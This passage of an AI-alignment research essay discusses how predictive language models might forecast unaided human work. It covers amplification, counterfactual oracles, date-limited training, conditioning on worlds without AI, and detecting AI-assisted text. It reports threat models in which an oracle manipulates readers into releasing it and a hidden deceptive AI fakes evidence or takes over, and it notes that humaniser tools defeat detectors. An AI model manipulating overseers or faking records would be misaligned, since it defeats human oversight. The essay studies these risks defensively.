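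HCH fails if every copy of Hugh passes the question on unchanged, as in the copying example. Then *c* equals 1 and any answer is consistent, because nobody works on the question. Hubinger and colleagues say that HCH should, in theory, have a single fixed point if each subquestion is strictly simpler than the original. The chain then has to reach questions that Hugh can answer alone. The researchers doubt that people can always divide questions this way, and actual training can only go to a finite depth.

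*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) reports an implementation of a related method, iterated amplification. To save human effort, its researchers trained a second model to predict how a person would choose subquestions and combine the answers. The person was responding to an assistant that was still learning, so the researchers kept updating this second model throughout training. Their experiments suggested that the process could be stable. They had an advantage over anyone predicting ordinary AI-assisted work, because their method records what the person did separately from what the assistant answered, and published papers rarely separate the two.

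If somebody plans to run imitative amplification anyway, Hubinger and colleagues think it might be harmless for the model to predict the result. Predicting the result of the training should be no worse than running the training, and it might save time. The argument shows only that accurate prediction adds no danger beyond that of amplification itself, not that amplification is safe. It also offers little to someone who wanted unaided work.

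They give two ways even this limited claim could fail. First, the model might predict something other than the amplification process, such as a malign superintelligence pretending to take part in it. Later models that try to predict the outcome would then have to predict the superintelligence too, so one bad prediction could corrupt the whole procedure. Second, early predictions could change the outcome. If people sometimes divide questions badly, there may be several fixed points, and the early models' predictions could determine which one the training reaches. A model that chose the most predictable fixed point could lead the training to an unsafe one.

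Feeding a predictive model its own research creates a further difficulty. If a user puts a year of predicted work into a new prompt as if it had appeared overnight, the prompt is much less plausible than one showing a year of ordinary progress. The model therefore has reason to assign a higher probability to a powerful AI having done the work. After enough rounds, it may correctly infer that a predictive model wrote the research, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model it infers might be a misaligned one.

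### Forecasts that nobody reads

The loop in the copying example would disappear if the researcher never saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this idea to design a "counterfactual oracle", a system that answers questions as if nobody would read its answers. As a worst case, they assume the system is arbitrarily intelligent and would manipulate its readers into releasing it if it could gain by doing so.

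On rare, random occasions, which they call erasure events, the oracle's answer stays hidden from everyone. An automated system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. If *F* is the quantity in question and *E* is an erasure event, the oracle earns the most by reporting

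$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$$

This is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies vanishes because events in the world where people read the answer don't affect the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly for erasure events but remained wrong when people saw its answers. For this company, only a prediction of 10.5 would have matched the profit earned after people saw it.

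A perfect counterfactual oracle would forecast *h*, the researcher's unaided answer, because it would predict what she would do with no forecast to copy. An error of two points would stay at two points. The design therefore gives the proposal to predict humans the estimate it needs of what people would do without the predictor, but gives up accuracy about what they will do with it. Sometimes users want this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks hope its warnings will prove false because somebody acted on them.

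The original design works only for questions that an automated system can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests it after an erasure. Much research has no such test. In the 2021 design, erasures occur only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so no real answers are withheld. But the system's answers then depend on how accurately it models that world.

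Hubinger and colleagues consider a version for predictive models that uses conditioning instead of rewards. They prefer a prompt in which people agree in advance to ignore the model's output if a random number generator produces a certain number, and it then does. If the prompt only described people ignoring a powerful model's output, their behaviour would be so odd that the model might infer that a deceptive AI had taken over. The random number gives an innocent explanation, but the prompt can't prove that the number was random, so the model might still assign some probability to an AI having tampered with the generator. The predicted people might also take the unlikely number as evidence that they were in a simulation, and behave differently.

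### Other predictors and benign assistants

Hiding one predictor's answer doesn't leave a person unaided if she can consult another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle could predict this, and its answer would then reflect the second oracle's influence. In the copying example, the researcher might lose access to one assistant, open another with the same two-point bias, and copy it 90% of the time. Her answers would still shift by 18 points, and an accurate counterfactual oracle would report the shifted figure. It is easy to keep two oracles apart in a laboratory, but many researchers now have several assistants.

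An answer that nobody reads can also affect the world if another model predicts it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case where a second model predicts what the first would have said and people read the second model's output. Similar models might not even need to predict each other. If a model accounts for the others producing roughly what it produces, it could select a forecast that comes true when all of them make it. Hubinger and colleagues would like a "consequence-blind" predictor, one that would ignore how its forecasts affect their own accuracy. But they find the idea hard to define because there are so many possible routes of influence, and they don't know how to train for it reliably.

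Because of these indirect routes, they think the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI systems at all. This is stricter than excluding only misaligned AI authors, because even a trustworthy forecaster can influence what it predicts, for example by starting a bank run.

Taken literally, the stricter requirement excludes the work of anyone whose world contains a powerful assistant, even if the assistant is benign and they never use it. The 2023 paper gives no threshold for how powerful is too powerful, but its reasoning suggests that the assistant's relationship to the predictor matters too. A chess engine chooses moves without forecasting what a language model will output, so it doesn't create this loop. A grammar checker may be closely related to the predictor, but people don't copy their conclusions from it. A research assistant that is built from the same model as the predictor,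 and that people consult about every important decision, creates the loop even if it is completely honest.

A slightly biased assistant shifts a single paper only a little if the author follows it half the time, and excluding her seems excessive. The requirement makes more sense for the ambitious requests Hubinger and colleagues have in mind, such as several years of predicted research. If the researchers in that prediction consult models related to the predictor throughout, they may rely on them more as the models improve, and so make fewer independent decisions that could correct a shared error.

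## Baselines from a time or world without AI assistants

Nobody had an AI research assistant until a few years ago, and people had already written an enormous amount by then. Someone who wants a model to predict unaided human work can therefore take the baseline from that period. They can also ask the model to predict a present or future without such assistants, perhaps because of a chip shortage or a collapse in funding.

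### Training only on older text

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model only on data from the past and having it predict no further than the present, to lower the probability it gives to a misaligned superintelligence already existing. Text that ends in 2021 contains less evidence for one than text that includes news from 2026. The cutoff has a more direct effect on ordinary assistants, because the older text contains hardly any work that people did with their help.

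The right cutoff depends on the kind of work. The end of 2021 is early enough for most prose, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but it is too late for Go, whose players had been learning from superhuman programs since 2016. Even prose from before the cutoff includes some AI writing. When GPT-3.5 produced an essay credited to "an AI writer", Hubinger and colleagues took this as a sign that its training data already contained many articles by AI systems.

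Researchers have trained several models only on text from before a set date, mostly to study history or to test financial forecasts without the outcomes being in the training data. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes the models with the closest cutoff to the one needed here. They have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on web text in chronological order, with a version saved for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2021 version is the last from before ChatGPT.

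Kelly and colleagues compare the 2024 version of their model with unrestricted models. It averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, while Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, averaged 69.2%. They conclude that excluding later text lowers performance very little and that the remaining gap is mostly due to scale. That seems generous, since their model got 54.4% on a set of easy science questions and Gemma got 81.8%. The scores also don't show how stopping in 2021 affects performance, because the 2024 version was trained on two years of text from after ChatGPT's release.

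Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *Introducing talkie*. They trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on English text from before 1931, and a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of computation on web text. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy.

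Levine and colleagues suspect that bad transcription explains part of the rest. In their experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of old texts as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model with a 2021 cutoff can learn from web pages, which need no scanning, but it would still lack later knowledge. After seeing some examples of Python code, models trained on text from before 1931 could write a few correct programs, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus.

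TypewriterLM has an even earlier cutoff, 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports HellaSwag scores for it and Talkie. In this test, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and random guessing scores 25%. Kelly and colleagues ran the same test separately, so the fairest comparisons in the table are within each row.

| Model | Last text | Parameters | Training text | HellaSwag | Unrestricted model |
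|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 36.1% | 65.9% (Qwen3-4B) |
| Talkie (Levine and colleagues) | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 49.8% | 65.9% (Qwen3-4B) |
| Largest model of Kelly and colleagues | 2024 | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 72.2% | 76.0% (Gemma-3-4B) |

Part of the older models' deficit comes from the test's modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the questions in 1800s prose, Talkie scored 52.3%, close to Qwen3-4B's 54.0%.

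### How later text gets in

A date limit excludes later text only if documents are dated correctly. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency leaked into an earlier version of Talkie, and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations into the current one, although Levine and colleagues had filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records that date every volume of a journal by the journal's first year. Later volumes of journals founded before 1913 therefore passed the filter, and information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached the model.

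Such leaks seem rare. Luo and colleagues asked five date-limited models, some of them in several versions, about 1,744 historical events, and none could correctly explain and date more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But the best version of TypewriterLM could do this for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, so the low rate for later events may partly reflect poor recall.

AI-assisted text would be harder to notice than a mention of Roosevelt. If somebody wrote a web page in 2019 and had an AI assistant rewrite it in 2025 without changing the date, the page might not contain any facts from after 2019, so testing the model's knowledge of later events wouldn't reveal the rewrite.

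AI influence can also return after pre-training. To turn Talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version answered in listicles after such training. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made from the words of a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words. Someone who only wants predictions of unaided work could avoid the problem by using the model from before this further training.

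### How far ahead an older model can look

A model whose training data ends in 2021 lacks most of the research on the AI systems people now want to make safe. Hubinger and colleagues would let it predict the years between the end of its training data and the date it was built. For a model built in 2026, that gap is about five years, but people had AI assistants for most of it. If the model forecasts well, it will predict the assistants too, so only about the first year offers work that is both new to the model and done largely without AI.

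A model that forecasts badly has the opposite problem. Levine and colleagues measured how well Talkie predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. People in that world would have no AI assistants, but they also couldn't do useful research on AI.

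Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a model trained without recent text may get a clue about later events from its own existence. If it can determine its size or how much text it was trained on, it may infer that people have learned to build large language models. It could then predict a world in which people use them.

### Asking a model trained on everything about the past

A weaker method is to train a model on all available text and put an old date, such as 2019, in the prompt. This may work for ordinary requests, because the model was trained on a vast number of real pages from that year. The method is harder to use when the user wants something that nobody produced in 2019.

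In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020 to a model whose training data runs to 2022 and shows that no such war happened. The model may continue the text as if the war were real, but it may also treat the text as fiction or as evidence that a deceptive superintelligence manipulated the past. A groundbreaking paper dated 2019 has a more mundane explanation, that someone wrote it recently with an AI assistant and misdated it. Hubinger and colleagues still call counterfactual prompts very promising if models can generalise well enough, because people could then ask about long alternative histories without AI.

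Chat models have trouble ignoring what they know. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) uses prompts that tell a model its memory ends on a certain date and that it must assume it never learned anything later. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 470 forecasting questions. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on questions settled before and after their real cutoffs. The paper found that telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a good substitute for actual ignorance.

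In one task from *ExAnte* (2025), now-old versions of GPT-4o and Claude relied on later knowledge in about 87% of their answers when the prompt gave no cue about time. Instructions helped on some kinds of question but not on others.

Training helps more. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had two models list dated evidence for predictions about share prices, athletes' salaries and court cases. Training rewarded the models for accuracy only when every answer in a group avoided later evidence. This reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But the method checks the dates of the facts a model cites, so a paragraph in the style of a 2026 assistant would pass if it contained no recent facts. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a model can set aside the influence of AI on how people write.

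### Worlds where AI development stalled

The other approach keeps the date in the present or future but changes what happened. Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompts describing a disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing, or an "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse. They even consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. The event can be undesirable, as long as it slows AI development a great deal and the model doesn't assign it too low a probability.

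The second condition is necessary because a hidden AI could have faked the evidence. Suppose the model gives probability *m* to a misaligned AI that already exists and can produce any observation the user might ask for. Let *x* be the probability that the requested world arises naturally, meaning without such an AI. The odds of a fake are then

$$\frac{m}{(1-m)\,x}$$

If *m* is 1 in 10,000 and *x* is 1 in 100,000, the odds are ten to one in favor of a fake. The table gives the probability of a fake for other requests, and for a model that assigns 100 times as much probability to a hidden AI.

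| Natural probability of the requested world | If a hidden AI has probability 1 in 10,000 | If a hidden AI has probability 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

Hubinger and colleagues think *m* could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictive model this powerful, if only because nobody can be sure what other laboratories have built. They also note that the limit depends on the probabilities the model assigns. If a user thinks nuclear war is fairly likely but the model, on good evidence, assigns it a probability near zero, a prompt about nuclear war is more dangerous than the user realises.

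The calculation assumes that the hidden AI knows exactly what evidence to fake. A commenter on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, James Lucassen's 2022 analysis of when to use such prompts, observed that an AI that had to guess would be a much less likely explanation. If it had a 1 in 10 chance of guessing right, the odds in the first example would fall from 10:1 to 1:1. The commenter suggested choosing the prompt at random from several that would work equally well.

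A reply showed why this might not help. Suppose there are four suitable events that can't happen together, each with a natural probability of 1 in 8. An AI that guesses which one the user will pick is right 1 time in 4, so the evidence still makes a hidden AI twice as likely as before. The user would get the same result by asking for a world in which any of the four happens. It is therefore better to ask for the broadest condition that is good enough, as Lucassen also advises, because specific details make a world less probable even when the user doesn't need them.

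### Removing everyday assistants as well

The real world may have no superintelligence, but it does have AI assistants, so a prompt describing 2026 without them conflicts with a current model's training data. A chip shortage would delay new systems, but existing ones could keep running in data centres, and smaller ones on people's own computers. An AI winter might end the research but leave existing products available. A prompt meant to elicit an unaided researcher's work therefore also has to describe people losing or giving up the assistants they already have.

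Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI development stalls with probability 1 in 100 and that people then stop using assistants with probability 1 in 500, for a combined probability of 1 in 50,000. If the probability that a hidden AI faked such a world is 1 in 10,000, conditioning on the stall alone gives about a 1% chance of a fake, but conditioning on a stall without assistants gives about 83%. The user wanted to exclude a familiar assistant that might introduce some bias, but now the model's most likely explanation is an AI that faked the whole world. Also asking for a research breakthrough would make the natural explanation even less likely.

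### When such a world is worth asking for

Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* describes a world that would have no everyday AI assistants. Humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2% of its income on alignment for the next two thousand years. The user asks the model to predict the textbook in which researchers publish their solution in the year 4000.

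Jermyn is enthusiastic about the idea, assuming the model stays accurate whatever the prompt describes, and considers it much less useful otherwise. A commenter objected that the most likely explanation for such a strange world might be that a deceptive AI had taken over and staged it, and preferred to request only worlds that are reasonably likely given the present one.

Jermyn later considered models that can't be conditioned on worlds very different from their own, and proposed milder conditions. For example, the United States might ban exports of AI chip designs, which would delay production for a few years while companies built new factories. The user would introduce larger social changes only after that, in small steps. This order makes a hidden AI a less likely explanation for a strange society, because the earlier steps have already made advanced AI unlikely.

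Lucassen instead compares the risk of asking for a world with the chance of succeeding some other way. Let *n* be the probability that the model would predict a natural world with no special conditions, and *c* the probability that a plan would succeed if people carried it out. If the user asks the model to predict a world where the plan succeeded, the probability that the success is natural is

$$\frac{nc}{nc + 1 - n}$$

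Lucassen treats every natural success as useful and every fake as fatal. If *n* is 99% and *c* is 10%, asking the model gives a 91% chance of a good result, compared with 10% for carrying out the plan. If *n* is only 50%, the chance falls to 9%, slightly worse than carrying out the plan. Prediction is better whenever *n* is greater than 1/(2 − *c*). A plan that is unlikely to work is therefore a good candidate for prediction, provided the model assigns a low probability to hidden AI.

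Lucassen also advises never using a condition whose probability is below the odds of a hidden AI multiplied by the odds of success by other means. If the hidden-AI odds are 1 in 10,000 and an alternative works half the time, the limit is 1 in 10,000. With the same hidden-AI odds, the earlier request for a world with probability 1 in 100,000 is worthwhile only if every alternative has less than about a 9% chance of success. Lucassen adds that even approaching the limit would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

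This analysis doesn't include everyday assistants, but the invented figures for the stall allow a comparison. The stall alone gives a 99% chance of a natural world, and excluding assistants as well lowers that to 17%. Even if each result ruined by assistants is as bad as a fake, excluding them is worthwhile only if they would ruin more than 83% of the otherwise good results, which familiar assistants probably wouldn't do.

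Lucassen's other suggestion combines this approach with training on older text. People in 2026 could train a model on text up to 2021 and ask it to predict what would have happened if researchers had followed a plan that now looks obviously better. Training on older text would lead the model to assign a lower probability to a hidden AI, and hindsight would help users choose a promising condition. But the plan must have been reasonably likely in 2021, and the longer the predicted history runs, the more likely somebody in it is to build a dangerous AI.

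### Exams, offline work, trials and declarations

A user can describe a single author who worked without an AI assistant instead of a whole world without them. People still work without AI in many ordinary situations, so a prompt describing one may be far more probable than one describing an AI winter. However, the model's only evidence that the situation was real is the prompt's own claim.

A supervised exam rules out most use of an assistant while the candidate is writing. The claim that the answers were written without AI could still be false if a candidate had a hidden phone or knew the questions in advance, or if somebody used AI to tidy up the answers before publishing them. The exam also doesn't exclude candidates who were taught by AI or who memorised AI-written paragraphs. The greater limitation is how much anyone can do in three hours. If the prompt describes a candidate solving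 a major research problem, the exam is no longer ordinary, and cheating becomes a good explanation.

Offline work allows more time. A researcher might spend six months at a remote station without internet access, which rules out assistants that run on a company's servers but not a model stored on her laptop or AI-written notes she brought with her. She would also still have whatever she learned from AI before the trip. She has to reconnect to publish, and may ask an assistant to edit the paper then.

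Researchers can randomly assign people to the no-AI arm of a trial. Participants then have an innocent reason not to use AI, and the researchers have a reason to check that they don't. Because assignment is random, the group isn't limited to people who dislike AI. Some participants may use it anyway, especially if they work at home, and the published data may not reveal this. Most will have learned from AI unless the trial excludes such people. They may also work worse than people did in 2019 because they have lost a tool they are used to.

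A signed declaration that no AI was used is the easiest condition to put in a prompt, but also the easiest to satisfy falsely. It rules out assistance only if the author is honest and means the same thing by "assistance" as the user does. Suppose 60 of every 100 papers are AI-assisted, and the declaration is signed by all 40 unaided authors and by 18 assisted ones who are lying or don't count help with grammar. Then 31% of the signed papers are AI-assisted. A cryptographic signature would prove who signed, but not how they worked. The usual wording also covers only the paper, so an author who learned the subject from AI can sign honestly.

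Users could combine these conditions, for example by describing a year-long trial at a supervised site with no internet access. This would rule out more kinds of cheating, but such trials are rare, so the description is less probable. Powerful AI systems would also remain elsewhere in the predicted world, and they could still fake the record or cause the self-fulfilling predictions that worry Hubinger and colleagues. To exclude people taught by AI, users would have to describe a trial whose participants had never used it, and in a field such as AI research there may soon be almost no such people.

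## Removing or labelling assisted text in the training data

A model trained only on old text lacks what people have learned since. Developers could instead use recent text and try to remove whatever AI systems wrote or helped to write. They could also keep that text and label it, so that users can ask for unassisted writing.

### What a model might learn from filtered text

Hubinger and colleagues describe how filtering might keep a model predicting human authors. Recent text mentions AI systems constantly, so a model trained on it will learn that they exist. If a filter removed everything those systems wrote, the model might also learn that their writing never appears in its training data. It would then predict a human author when a user requested an excellent proof, even if it had learned that AI systems write most of the excellent proofs.

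Removing or labelling assisted text would be a very strong protection. If the model starts with zero probability that an author is AI-assisted, that probability stays at zero however much AI improves the work.

Missing even a few AI-written texts is enough to lose the protection that filtering provides. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, the rule "never predict AI output" no longer fits the data once any AI output gets through, so the model is unlikely to learn it. The model may instead learn that AI output is rare, and so assign a small starting probability to an AI author, which a demanding request can greatly increase.

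Even with a perfect filter, a model might learn that its data contains only text that looks human to a detector, and then predict an assisted author whose wording would pass the detector. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar concern about deleting inconvenient facts from training data, which they say works only if the model doesn't start predicting the filtering process. They add that nobody understands how models generalise the details of data collection.

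### How much assisted text remains

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 texts are AI-assisted. A filter catches 90% of the assisted texts and wrongly removes 1% of the others. That leaves 40 assisted texts and 594 others, so 6.3% of the remaining corpus is assisted. If the filter catches only half of the assisted texts, as it might when the editing is light, 200 remain and the share is 25%. In general, the share is

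$$\frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r)+(1-a)(1-w)}$$

where *a* is the assisted share before filtering, *r* is the proportion of assisted texts that the filter catches, and *w* is the proportion of other texts that it wrongly removes.

A remainder of 6.3% matters more when the request is demanding. If assisted texts are ten times as likely to reach the requested quality, as in the earlier example, the probability of an assisted author is 40% after the better filter, 77% after the worse one, and 87% without a filter. To lower it to 5%, a filter would have to catch about 99.2% of assisted texts.

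### Why assisted text is harder to remove

A filter can discard the whole of a text that an AI system wrote alone, but assisted text mixes human and AI wording without a clean boundary. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, asked 99 people to write in an editor that logged every change they or an AI assistant made. The resulting dataset, AITDNA, has 362 texts. On average, a text is 459 words long and switches between human and AI wording about 23 times, or roughly once every 20 words.

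Cutting the AI's words from an assisted text would leave fragments, and many of the remaining human words would continue or answer something the AI wrote. Removing the whole text would also discard the person's work, including any recent knowledge, which was the reason for using new data.

Labelling the AI-written words in a text does not record what an AI deleted. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to mark the individual words that an AI editor had changed. To make the training labels, they compared each edited text with its original and classified the words as kept, substituted or inserted. Deleted words got no label, because they have no position in the edited text. If an assistant's only change is to remove the sentence in which a researcher admits a weakness in her experiment, all the remaining words are hers and would be labelled as kept.

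People can also edit the signs of AI out of a text. MixDetect scores each text from 0 to 1 for the overall extent of AI editing. When professional writers edited AI-generated text, the main version of the detector gave a lower score in 97% of cases, with an average fall of 0.19. In another dataset of expert edits, the score fell in 67%. A filter that uses such scores will tend to miss the texts people reworded most, although the argument may still be the AI's.

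### What detectors catch

Mixed text is difficult to classify. In *Automatic Authorship Analysis in Human-AI Collaborative Writing*, Richburg, Bao and Carpuat (2024) used essays and stories that people had written with GPT-3, now a very old model. Their classifiers separated human text from AI text fairly well but did worse when AI text that a person had edited was a third category.

Newer detectors are much better, and their results depend heavily on the kind of editing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three AI models edit 1,000 human texts in many ways, producing 273,420 edited versions for analysis. A simple classifier based on 14 features of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, recognised fully AI-generated text well but was much worse at separating edited texts from human ones, because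 editing left a different pattern and kept the text close to the original style.

EditLens, a detector designed for AI editing, caught 91% of the edited texts when set to flag 5% of human ones. This is probably close to the best case, because the editing instructions came from the paper that introduced EditLens and asked for changes to 30–70% of the text. Shan and colleagues found that edited text became easier to separate from human text the more it was edited.

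In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found lower detection rates for 642 abstracts of academic papers. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract, then tested Pangram's detector and a commercial rival, GPTZero. For abstracts first published between 2013 and 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Neither flagged any of the originals. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the full paper, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%. This is good evidence that assisted text is harder to detect than autonomous text. Gemini could make any changes that improved the prose, so the rates for simple grammar correction could be even lower.

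The table applies these rates to a corpus that is 40% assisted. The last column assumes that assisted texts are ten times as likely as unassisted ones to meet a demanding request.

| Filter | Assisted texts caught | Other texts removed | Assisted share left | Chance of an assisted author for demanding work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 40% | 87% |
| Invented, heavier editing | 90% | 1% | 6.3% | 40% |
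| Invented, light editing | 50% | 1% | 25% | 77% |
| EditLens (Shan and colleagues) | 91% | 5% | 6% | 39% |
| Pangram on improved abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 64% | 0% | 19% | 70% |
| GPTZero on improved abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 38% | 0% | 29% | 81% |

A real corpus would contain many kinds of text, and detectors can do much worse on an unfamiliar kind. Bao and colleagues tested how well EditLens sorts texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. It scored 0.88 on its own test set and 0.67 on emails, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed texts and false alarms. MixDetect fell less, from 0.92 to 0.87. But the rating it gave a text barely changed when an AI editor had only been told to fix mistakes, so a filter based on it would probably let most proofread text through.

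Filters also remove unaided text unevenly. *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of 13 public detectors and academic writing by non-native speakers of English, found that professional human editing alone can change a detector's output. Bao and colleagues saw no such effect when people revised their own essays, so the effect may depend on the detector or on who does the editing. If a filter mistakes polished human prose for AI text, it removes some of the best unaided writing, which the proposal most needs.

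### What counts as AI text

Dycke and colleagues argue that detector results are hard to compare because researchers mean different things by "AI-generated text". They identify five definitions in earlier work and add two. Some are based on who produced a document, passage or sentence. Others are based on what the writer asked the AI to do, whether a sentence contributes a key idea, or whether the wording resembles a collection of human text or the author's own earlier writing.

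A detector's measured accuracy depends on whether lightly polished text counts as human. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) counts it as human. GPT-4o, acting as the detector, correctly labelled as human 99% of untouched articles and 87% of those that a Llama model had polished at a 25% setting. For someone who wants to remove every assisted text, GPT-4o missed 87% of the polished articles.

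AITDNA's error rates need similar care. Dycke and colleagues counted a document as AI text if at least half its words came from the AI. By that standard, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of human documents and GPTZero 11.5%, while seven of the eight freely available detectors flagged more than 95%. The published scores imply that 148 documents counted as human, but only 95 documents in total came from sessions without an AI assistant. The other 53 may contain a good deal of AI text, and the researchers counted a detector's verdict of "mixed" as "AI".

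Pangram flagged 23 documents (15.5%). All of them could be assisted, in which case a filter meant to keep only unaided work should remove them, or all could be unaided. Pangram therefore wrongly flagged between zero and 24% of the unaided texts.

A developer might want to keep proofread text and remove only text with a larger AI contribution. Dycke and colleagues tested something close to this by allowing AI sentences only if the writer had asked for help with language. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero each scored about 0.25 out of 1 on this test, compared with more than 0.9 for classifying whole documents. Both rely on traces of AI in the wording, which are weak evidence of what the writer asked for.

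### Writers who expect a detector

Writers who know that a detector will check their work may change how they use AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work, with access to an AI chatbot. He warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. 251 judges then read pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which was "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time.

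The warning didn't stop most people from using AI. Typical submissions in both groups were almost word-for-word copies of something the chatbot had written, and the groups' texts were very similar in vocabulary, sentence structure and other measured features. Some warned writers used no AI, and judges were especially likely to think one of them was human. Without that person's two texts, the figure falls to 52%, which could easily be chance. The groups were also very small, and Tabach assigned people alternately rather than at random. The experiment is weak evidence that warnings make AI text look more human, but it suggests that a warning alone won't produce unaided text.

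Writers can avoid detection more easily by using a "humaniser", a tool that rewrites text to get past detectors. Karr and colleagues put their AI-written and AI-improved abstracts through a commercial one, Undetectable AI, after which Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than 4%. If every assisted author used such a tool, filtering would reduce the assisted share in the worked example only from 40% to about 39%.

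### Labels instead of deletion

Developers could keep assisted text and label each document with its source, date and degree of assistance. A user who wanted unaided work would start the prompt with the "unaided" label. The model could still learn facts and methods from assisted papers. It would only need to learn that AI text is less common under the "unaided" label, not that it never appears there.

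Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling text with its date and web address, placing the labels at random points in the text between special markers. They credit this design to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Because a label can come partway through a text, the model must learn to predict it from the text before it. If labels also recorded AI help, a developer could give the model an unlabelled paper, add the opening marker, and check the probability it assigns to "unaided". This would measure the model's estimate better than asking it who wrote the paper, since published papers rarely mention AI help.

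Some evidence suggests that models can use labels of this kind. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and others put each page's web address before its text for most of training. One model trained this way matched the performance of a model trained without the addresses, using a third less data. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address reduced harmful output, and starting it with an invented quiz-site address improved answers to general-knowledge questions. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan and others found that labels for topic and format didn't speed up training but gave users more control over the output.

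These results are encouraging, but a page's address and topic are much easier to establish than how its author worked. The quiz site also shows that a false label can affect the output, because the model responds to what it has learned to associate with the label. An "unaided" label is therefore only as reliable as the process used to assign it during training.

If authors label their own texts, some will misreport. If 5% of the texts labelled "unaided" were assisted, that may be acceptable for ordinary requests. But when a request is for work that assisted authors are ten times as likely to produce as unaided ones, there is a 34% chance that a text with the "unaided" label had an assisted author. Treating every paper without a disclosure as unaided would be far worse, since more than half of the astronomy papers without one in 2025 had AI help.

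A detector could assign the labels instead. MixDetect estimates both the proportion of words that an AI changed and how much it changed them. An AI might change 60% of a text's words slightly (an intensity of 0.2) or 15% of them substantially (an intensity of 0.8). Both give an overall score of 0.12, so a useful label would record the two numbers separately. Neither number would show that an AI had suggested the text's central idea.

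The label could also include the type of evidence that a text was unaided. Developers could label a text "verified unaided" if somebody wrote it in a monitored editor, and "declared unaided" if they have only the author's word for it. The model could then learn any difference between the two groups. Hubinger and colleagues think developers should keep the labels in the training data as accurate as possible and make their accuracy obvious to the model, so that it has no reason to predict false ones.

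Verified text would be expensive to collect, however. Dycke and colleagues gathered 452 texts in supervised sessions and kept only 362, discarding any into which the writer had pasted a long passage from elsewhere. Their rule was deliberately strict and may have excluded some texts written without assistance. Even so, a collection large enough to train a model on unaided research would need far more writers and much longer sessions.

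### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

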